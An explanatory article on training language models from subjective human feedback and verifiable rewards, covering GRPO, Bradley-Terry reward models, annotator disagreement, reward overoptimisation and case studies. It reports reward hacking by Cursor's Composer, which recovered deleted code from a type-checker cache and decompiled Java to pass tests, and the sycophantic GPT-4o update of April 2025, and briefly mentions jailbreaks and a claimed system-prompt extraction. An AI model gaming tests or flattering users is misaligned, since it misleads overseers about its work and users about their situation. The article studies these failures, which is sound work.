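# Learning from subjective human feedback when training language models

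## What kinds of feedback are language models trained on?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a huge amount of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009.

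Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and much of it consists of feedback on the model's own answers. Some feedback comes from a procedure that anyone could run again with the same result, such as a set of tests for a program. Other feedback is a person's opinion, such as that one answer reads better than another or that a reply was too cold. Opinion became prominent first, when OpenAI emphasized its role in training ChatGPT at the model's release in 2022. Since late 2024, checkable results have made up a growing share of the feedback, but developers still use opinion too.

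### Tokens, policies and the stages of post-training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities, and training changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the model being trained.

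Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as it predicted web text during pretraining. This teaches the model to answer prompts, but it cannot teach the model what to avoid, because every example is one to imitate.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses feedback on whole answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores new answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, it used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with compared answers for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

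Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert gives the example of a model that must add up the prime numbers below 20. A script extracts the final number and awards 1 if it is 77, otherwise 0. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term in 2024 for Tülu 3, an open model trained on roughly a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then on about 10,000 prompts in a small RLVR stage. DeepSeek R1, which made RLVR famous in January 2025, still used only about 5% of its computing for post-training. Developers have since put much more computing into this stage.

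### How a score becomes a weight update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek, is a convenient example because it needs little machinery. It compares several answers to one prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The model writes four versions, a script runs the unit tests, and one version passes, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO turns each score into an advantage, a measure of how far the answer beats its group:

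A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, G is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation of the scores. The passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing answer gets about −0.58.

For every token in every answer, the training software then computes a gradient, the direction to adjust the weights to make that token more likely at that point in the text. It multiplies the gradient by the answer's advantage, so a positive advantage moves the weights in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The software adds up the results and adjusts the weights slightly, and the model writes a new batch of answers. If all four versions pass, or all four fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the adjustment.

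Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a good first line in a failing program becomes less likely along with the bug.

Advantages are calculated the same way whatever the source of the scores. If a reward model scores four letters of condolence at 2.1, 1.4, 1.3 and 0.8, the advantages are about +1.51, 0, −0.22 and −1.29. If it rates the letters almost equally, at 1.41, 1.40, 1.40 and 1.39, the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, nearly as strong a push as before. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, and when the scorer is estimating taste, those differences may well be noise. Lambert describes a variant that drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts whose answers score almost alike. However, dropping it weakens the signal from hard problems that only one answer in the group solved, where a test result is most useful.

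GRPO is on-policy, meaning it trains the model on answers the current model produced, whereas SFT trains it on answers from elsewhere. This matters because feedback about a fault the model no longer has, or never had, does little to improve the model. People use "on-policy" more loosely for preference data, where the answers should come from the current family of models but not necessarily the latest version.

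Two brakes keep the updates from running away. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. The other brake is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, with P the trained model's probabilities and Q those of the model before training. If only two tokens are possible and training has moved one of them from 0.5 to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.19. If training had changed neither probability, it would be 0. RLHF maximises the reward minus β times this quantity, so a larger β penalises divergence more heavily. The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised far enough against it produces answers that score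 well but read badly. Lambert reports that many teams have dropped the penalty with the move to RLVR. A policy has less room to exploit a correct answer key than a model of someone's preferences.

### From unit tests to a letter of condolence

Verifiable feedback is a result that a fixed procedure can check. Subjective feedback is a person's judgement of an answer when there is no agreed external test for it. Most requests fall somewhere between the two.

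The Fibonacci function is near the verifiable end. Its tests run in milliseconds and give the same result every time, although they cover only the inputs their writer thought of and don't measure whether the code is readable. A letter of condolence is near the other end. A script can check that it names the right person and stays under 200 words, but two sensible readers may disagree about whether it would comfort this widow, coming from this sender, and no one has a reference answer that would settle the disagreement.

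Suppose a patient asks whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug. A reader can look up whether the two interact and what the maximum dose is, but not how much detail a worried person can take in or whether the warning should come before the reassurance. An answer to the patient involves both kinds of question, often in the same sentence.

So it is more accurate to call particular features of an answer verifiable than to call a whole task verifiable. Some training systems still treat each response as either verifiable or open-ended. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, the main reward comes from a rule-based checker if the response is verifiable and from a reward model if it is open-ended. This is sensible for equations and poems but awkward for the patient example. Verifiable tasks also involve matters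 of taste. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to check a mathematical answer does not settle what to reward or by how much, and that developers may also care about style, consistency or length.

### The forms in which opinion arrives

| Form | What the trainer learns | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two answers someone prefers; not why, nor whether either is good | High: paid annotators read both answers in full |
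| Rating (say, 1 to 5) | How good one answer seemed to one rater, on that rater's private scale | Similar per judgement, with one answer to read |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one answer, with no reason | Almost nothing in a live product, but only from users who click |
| Edits kept or undone | Which passages the user accepted; the reason is a guess | Little, where the product is an editor that logs changes |
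| Follow-up message | Often the fault, sometimes the remedy, mixed with new requests | Nothing to collect; real work to interpret |
| Written critique | What is wrong, where, and how to mend it | Highest per answer: a skilled reader's time |
| Rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted) | Which stated criteria the answer meets | Effort to write, then cheap to reuse |

The edits and the follow-up messages are implicit feedback: the user was trying to get something done and not to grade anybody.

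Reward models are trained mostly on comparisons, because people can usually say which of two poems is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. But a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. In early work at Anthropic, annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, which could carry three bits, but the researchers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. The label also records only which answer was better, even if both were wrong.

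Developers pay a lot for this modest yield. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a small contract with a data vendor that costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks. Much of the data in the early batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Teams cannot stockpile comparisons either, because these should concern the current model's answers. Checking answers is far cheaper. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of methods for training AI agents, attributes the appeal of outcome rewards to their low cost and high reliability, since only the final answer needs to be verified.

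In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes written critiques and other alternatives to pairwise comparison as "richer signal, harder collection" and adds that developers seldom use them extensively. Written comments are also hard to use in training. GRPO requires a numerical reward, which a comment like "this is kind, but you mention the will too early" doesn't provide. Converting the comment to a 3 out of 5 loses what was useful in it.

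Yet a language model can act on that comment immediately if it appears in the conversation. This is in-context learning, in which the model changes its behaviour in response to examples, instructions, complaints or other text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If a user asks for a warmer letter, the next draft is usually warmer, but the effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation. Self-distillation is an attempt to train that temporary change into the weights.

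### Reward models and LLM judges

Reinforcement learning needs scores far faster than people can supply them. A run that generates 32 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts needs about a million scores, each for an answer the model wrote within the last few minutes. A substitute for human raters therefore has to provide the scores.

The reward model is the older stand-in for human judgment. Developers usually take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number instead of a next token, and train it on human comparisons until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. Because of the statistics behind this method, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. An LLM judge, or generative reward model, is a language model that assesses the answer in text, often against a rubric, and ends with a score or a verdict.

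*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes combining three sources of feedback because each has different weaknesses. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what someone can state as a rule. Trained outcome reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but a policy can more easily learn superficial patterns that score well, which is one kind of reward hacking. Generative judges are less vulnerable to this, but their scores vary more from one evaluation to the next.

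### What developers do in 2026

Such mixtures are now normal. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combined deterministic rules, a reward model trained on human preference annotations and a critique model in one round of GRPO. For *GLM-5*, the developers divided the goals of general training into correctness, "emotional intelligence" (empathy, insight and a natural style) and task-specific quality, such as in role-play or translation. They treat correctness as a precondition, reasoning that a polished answer with a factual error misleads people. They also used answers by human experts to anchor the style, because they had observed that a model trained only on model-written text drifts toward verbose and formulaic prose.

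DeepSeek relied even less on human annotators. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rules and test cases handle the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the company replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative judge that uses rubrics. The judge is the model being trained, so reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answering. The company reports better performance with only a minimal set of human annotations. This reduces annotation work, but it also means that little besides the rubrics and those few annotations can correct any preferences the model already has.

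The American companies publish less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training material, along with instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. Neither passage gives proportions, and Lambert considers the balance between human and AI preferences in leading models unknown.

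Checkable rewards are easy to compute and have greatly improved language models at mathematics and code. Developers still train on people's opinions, mostly because many user requests have no checkable answer. When someone wants a difficult email rewritten, neither they nor the developer has a unit test for the result. Even where a test exists, it doesn't measure whether the explanation was clear or the tone bearable, and users notice both. Lambert observes that reasoning models, the ones most heavily trained on verifiable rewards, still go through large amounts of RLHF.

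## Why is an opinion harder to learn from than a test result?

Reinforcement learning can use the score from a unit test directly, but developers need a rule to turn votes between two answers into scores. Most use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which also suits ranking sports teams from match results. The rule relies on assumptions about voters, and much of the difficulty of learning from opinions comes from real people violating them.

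### The Bradley–Terry model

Give each answer a score r, higher for better. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, if a share p of people prefer A, its lead is ln(p / (1 − p)). To train a reward model, developers adjust its weights to minimise the average of −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the votes. A vote contributes 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1, so training makes the scores agree more closely with the votes.

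*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes what must be true of annotators for the Bradley-Terry model to be correct. Each answer must have one fixed true value, which all annotators judge on the same scale. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal error and picks whichever answer seems better. The difference between the errors on the two answers must be drawn independently for each comparison, always from the same distribution.

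Even if all this holds, votes determine the scores only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every score leaves every difference, and therefore every probability, unchanged, as *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains. Annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A letter of condolence that scores 2.1 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.4. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores from two whole domains aren't comparable either if no comparisons link them. The constant matters if a developer discards every answer below some fixed score, whatever the prompt, but not in GRPO, which cancels it by subtracting the group's mean score.

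The size of a lead is also easy to misread because it reflects how consistently people vote, not how much they care. The lead is enormous if everyone finds one greeting very slightly nicer than another and votes accordingly, but it is only 0.41 if 60% of users badly need an answer that the other 40% mildly dislike.

Reward models also have few votes to learn from for each answer. Sun and colleagues compare reward modelling with the chatbot arena, a public site where people vote between answers from competing models. The arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, and each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer is compared only once, so the reward model has to infer its score from features of its text and from votes on similar answers.

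### How many votes does it take?

Suppose 60% of users prefer the brief version of an answer. A developer who asks n of them gets a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) around the observed share. A result of 60% excludes an even split only if that margin is smaller than 0.1, which takes about 92 votes. But half the time the sample will come out below 60%, so a developer who wants an 80% chance of a clear result needs roughly 190 votes. If the true split is 55/45, the developer needs about 380 votes even without requiring that 80% chance.

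By contrast, if a function should return 55 for the tenth Fibonacci number and returns 54, one run is enough to show that it has a bug. A pass proves less than a failure, but in either case repeating the same test any number of times adds no information.

Datasets usually have between one and five votes on each pair of answers. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, a label based on a single vote matches the minority's choice 40% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes lowers this to 35%, and taking the majority of five lowers it to 32%. Paying for five times as many votes therefore reduces it by only 8 percentage points.

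Developers can use such labels because the reward model pools them. Thousands of votes on brief and long answers to different prompts can give a good estimate of how people feel about length, even if each vote is nearly random. Pooling therefore makes up for the shortage of votes on any one comparison, but it reduces only random error. If 40% of people want long answers, that disagreement will remain even after a million votes.

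### Careless errors and real disagreement

So the reason annotators disagree matters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by lapses of attention, vague guidelines or clerical mistakes from disagreement caused by annotators' own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can reduce the first kind, but they can reduce the second only by telling annotators whose taste to imitate.

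*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured disagreement between annotators in two datasets built mostly from real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the answers in each of about 12,000 pairs on a five-point scale. Leaving out slight preferences and ties, annotators favoured opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

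They then read samples of the contested pairs to find out what people had disagreed about. People can disagree about one pair for several reasons, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Source of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one fair reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
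| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row looks much like carelessness, and even there some annotators may have seen the mistake and considered it less serious. Most of the rest comes from differences in taste or ambiguous prompts. For example, when a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server's strengths in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable responses.

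The percentages are rough. Three of the researchers labelled 50 pairs from each dataset to check the categories, and their kappa was just under 0.6. Reading the two answers also can't show whether an annotator clicked the wrong button. But the percentages would have to be far off for disagreement to be mostly noise. Agreement is low elsewhere too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. It is hard to know how the leading companies' annotators compare because, as Lambert notes, no open model had come with its full human preference data and collection methods as of 2026.

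Standard practice hides disagreement among annotators. Developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–2 vote produces the same label as a 5–0 vote. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out the most contested examples altogether. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on such data and found that the models favored one answer almost as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart where they had strongly preferred opposite answers. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, the gap was 0.86. Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice did not fix the problem.

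Careless votes do more harm than random noise would, because tired annotators fall back on habits, and many annotators have the same ones. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer largely decides the vote, and others have documented a bias toward long or flattering answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) works out the consequences mathematically. Bradley–Terry scores can represent a shared habit, such as favouring a familiar format, perfectly well. When the habit outweighs the difference in quality that annotators notice, the fitted scores rank two answers the opposite way from how the same people would rank them after careful thought. More votes then make the reward model more confident in the wrong order, and a good fit to the data doesn't reveal the error.

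### What happens when different people's votes are pooled

If people want different things, a reward model that assigns each answer a single score has to compromise between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves what that compromise is. The paper calls anything that affects a vote but that the reward model cannot observe "hidden context", such as who is voting, what instructions they had, or what they hoped to get. With unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule with well-known oddities. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the others.

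When readers disagree, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the data, even if no reader changes their mind. Suppose readers compare three drafts of a condolence letter: a brief one, a long one, and the long one with a poem added. Three readers in five prefer the brief letter, then the long one, then the one with the poem. The other two prefer the long letter, then the one with the poem, then the brief one. The brief letter beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. The long letter gets only 40% of the votes against the brief one, but everyone prefers it to the version with the poem, so its average is 0.7. A reward model that ranks by average win rate therefore puts the long letter first, although most readers prefer the brief one. If the draft with the poem is removed from the dataset, the brief letter ranks first.

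Votes also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, trained on votes from its mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users find the information a small nuisance, worth −1 to them, and it is worth +10 to the other 20%, then including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 on average. Users would still vote four to one against it, and the chatbot would learn to leave it out.

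The researchers prove that no algorithm can recover the average from the same votes in every case, because "I prefer B" looks the same from a person who barely cares and a person whose education depends on it. They also prove that the Borda ranking and the average ranking coincide if hidden differences between people add the same spread to the value of every answer, independently for each answer. Random error roughly fits this condition, and Bradley–Terry handles it well. Pooling fails when particular kinds of answer divide people, and Zhang and colleagues found that real disagreements follow this pattern.

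Sometimes no set of scores can match the votes. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

One remedy is to have the reward model output a range of scores instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of their model did so on 13% when they scored each answer by the low end of its range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons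 was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. Scoring by the low end allowed for caution about answers that divide people, but the model could not determine which side was right because it had no access to which annotators had judged which quality.

### How a 60% preference becomes 98% of answers

Up to this point the minority has lost a ranking. Training then makes the loss much larger. Take the brief and long answers again, with 60% of users preferring the brief one and a reward model that has learned this exactly. The lead is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, which is small. With β again as the weight of the KL penalty, the policy that RLHF aims for has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

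new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

If the starting policy gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of a brief answer become e^(0.41 / 0.1), or about 58 to 1. The trained model then gives the brief answer about 98% of the time, even though 40% of users prefer the other one.

This happens even with honest votes and a perfect reward model, because the penalty coefficient β raises the odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β, in this case the tenth power. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme version preference collapse, where a model trained with no penalty always gives the answer that a 51% majority prefers. Setting β to 1 would reproduce the 60/40 split, but only because the starting model gave both kinds of answer equally often. A model that began with 80% brief answers would end at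 86%. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety in the output, and whose optimum matches the votes whatever the starting point. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

Whether a model should match the proportions of the votes depends on the task. If 60% of users prefer brief answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model that answers briefly 98% of the time pleases about 60% of them. A model that mixes 60% brief and 40% long pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, because it often gives the long answer to someone who wanted the brief one. Proportions are valuable when the model is reporting on opinion, as in Xiao and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain that wants to know how many customers would order a vegan dish. For an ordinary request, varying the answer at random does little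 for the minority. It would help more to know which kind of user is asking, but a pooled reward model discards that information.

Checkable rewards can narrow a model's output too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that weak regularisation tends to concentrate the policy even when several answers earn the same verifiable reward. This loss of variety is sometimes serious, but if the model settles on one of several correct proofs, the user still gets a correct proof.

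### When the reward model becomes the target

A reward model makes errors even where everybody agrees, and reinforcement learning can train the policy to exploit them. This is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it first. Human votes were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

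The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. They tried two ways of optimising: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The score peaks at d = α / 2β. At twice that distance it is back to zero, and the answers are no better than before any optimisation. Larger proxies and more data pushed the peak up. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were scarcely better than guessing. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence; it worked much like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues warn that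 this may depend on their settings.

That curve has two causes. Picking the answer with the highest score partly means picking one whose score is too high by chance. If errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of any apparent gain is real. This alone would slow progress but not reverse it, at least for well-behaved errors. Since the gold score fell, the policy must also have learned to produce kinds of answer that the proxy systematically overrated. Lambert describes the same pattern in practical training runs, where the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline, and lists wordy, confident-sounding answers as a typical symptom.

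Leaving out the reward model doesn't help. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO and related methods. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the decline can begin before the model finishes its first pass through the data.

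Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much the number of votes matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now proposed one:

gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is smaller than ln M, letting the policy move further improves it. Beyond that point, further movement exploits the proxy's errors, and only more comparisons help, though very slowly. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the best achievable gain closely followed the predicted curve. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500, from one end of that range to the other, raises √ln M by only about 40%.

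The curve had much the same shape when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. This is only partly reassuring about careless annotators, because the noise came from the Bradley–Terry formula, so every flip was independent and every label still referred to one shared scale. Real annotators have common habits and conflicting tastes, so their labels can break both assumptions. The experiment is better read as showing the most that opinions can deliver when people behave as the formula assumes. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences as what to test next.

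### Training on judgements that are often wrong

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, ICLR 2025) examines what happens when the errors are not independent. The researchers chose tasks with known answers, including school mathematics and database queries, and withheld those answers from training. Instead, a small language model wrote the example solutions and judged which of two answers was better. It made the mistakes of a weak student, which tended to follow a pattern. A larger model learned first from the examples, by supervised fine-tuning, and then from the judgements, by DPO.

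After fine-tuning on the small model's examples, the larger model was more accurate than the small one, but much less accurate than correct examples would have made it. DPO then improved it little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. When the researchers replaced the small model's judgements with ones based on the correct answers, DPO did improve the model. The task, model and algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the source of the judgements.

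The KL penalty, which limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, explains why. When the judgements were correct, a weak penalty gave the best results because the model needed to move a long way to unlearn the bad examples. When the judgements were unreliable, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation, and only a strong penalty gave any improvement. But a strong penalty also kept the model close to the mistakes it had already learned, so no setting both prevented overoptimisation and let the model unlearn those mistakes.

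Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the examples instead of steering the model:

1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot repeat a memorised mistake.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing example.
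4. Replace the example where the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round, taking the most confident judgements first.
5. Fine-tune a fresh model on the revised examples, and repeat.

This method beat DPO in all four simulated settings, and its examples became more accurate from round to round. A wrong judgement spoils one example among many, whereas in DPO it becomes part of what the model is trained towards. Performance fell when the researchers replaced examples with new answers without asking the judge, so the judgements were still necessary.

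Ye and colleagues repeated their comparison of refinement and DPO with people in a hurry. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the term "random forest", described an unmapped wood. Another worker later preferred the model's explanation, that it is a machine-learning method built from many decision trees, so that explanation replaced the first. Refinement again improved the model more than DPO, whose gains either came slowly or levelled off. But there were only two rounds, a language model did the grading, and the results suggested that people could compare such answers fairly well even under time pressure. The study also compared refinement only with DPO, not with reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model.

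More importantly, nearly all of this concerns judges who are wrong about something. Refinement works because one example is better and even a poor judge picks it more often than not. If two readers want different letters, neither letter is better in that sense, and each round of refinement would move the dataset towards the judge's taste.

### Tests can be gamed too

Models also exploit checkable rewards such as unit tests, sometimes ingeniously. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's post about its coding model, describes an example. To create training tasks, an agent deleted one feature from a working program that had a large set of tests. Composer then had to write the feature again, and the tests supplied the reward.

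As Composer improved, it found ways to complete tasks without doing the intended work. In one task, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, a tool that records what kinds of data each function takes and returns. It worked out the file's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct an outside library's programming interface. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring tools and concluded that training at this scale needs increasing care.

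Tests aren't safe to optimise against either. A policy under enough pressure will find the holes in a test suite just as it finds the holes in a reward model, and an unnoticed hole does the same damage in both. But once developers find a hole in a test, they can fix it without asking anyone's opinion. Cursor could point to the cached file that Composer had read, and anyone who saw the log would agree that this was not the intended exercise. A developer can delete such files, run the task again and rescore every earlier attempt.

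Suppose a reward model has taught a chatbot to write long answers. The developer can see that the answers are longer, but not how much of the extra length is a fault, because some of the annotators who voted for it were skimming and others wanted the detail. Finding out requires collecting more votes from people who will again disagree, and someone still has to decide whose preference the model should follow.

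## What have developers seen when they trained on users' reactions?

Paid annotators judge answers to other people's prompts, while users of a product react to answers to their own. Users click a thumb or heart icon, keep or delete a suggested line of code, and continue the conversation or leave. These reactions are cheap to collect and come from the people the model is supposed to serve. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have all trained models on them and described the results. In each case the model became better at getting the reaction, sometimes by being more useful and sometimes by other means.

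### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had begun withdrawing it by 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company had trained and tested the update.

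In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, developers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scored each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it was correct, whether it was safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour) and whether users liked it. The weights on these signals shape the resulting model.

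The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

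Adding a new reward can make a model more flattering even if the old reward doesn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 10%, the frank answer scores 0.7 points higher overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

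It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but each may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, may also have mattered. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and that it included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing the system prompt late on Sunday night.

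OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI also conceded in a question session on Reddit that it "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated that feedback. Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward, which would isolate the reward's effect.

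Before launch, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations, in which it answered fixed sets of prompts, including some about behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of people on the old model. Users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each model before release, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test, despite the concerns of a few staff.

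The A/B test was almost certain to favor the model, because the test counted thumbs-up, among other things, and the developers had just trained the model to earn them. A model trained this way will do well on such a test whatever it learned to do to earn thumbs-up. The testers' unease was vaguer, but it was the only evidence that did not come from a metric close to the reward.

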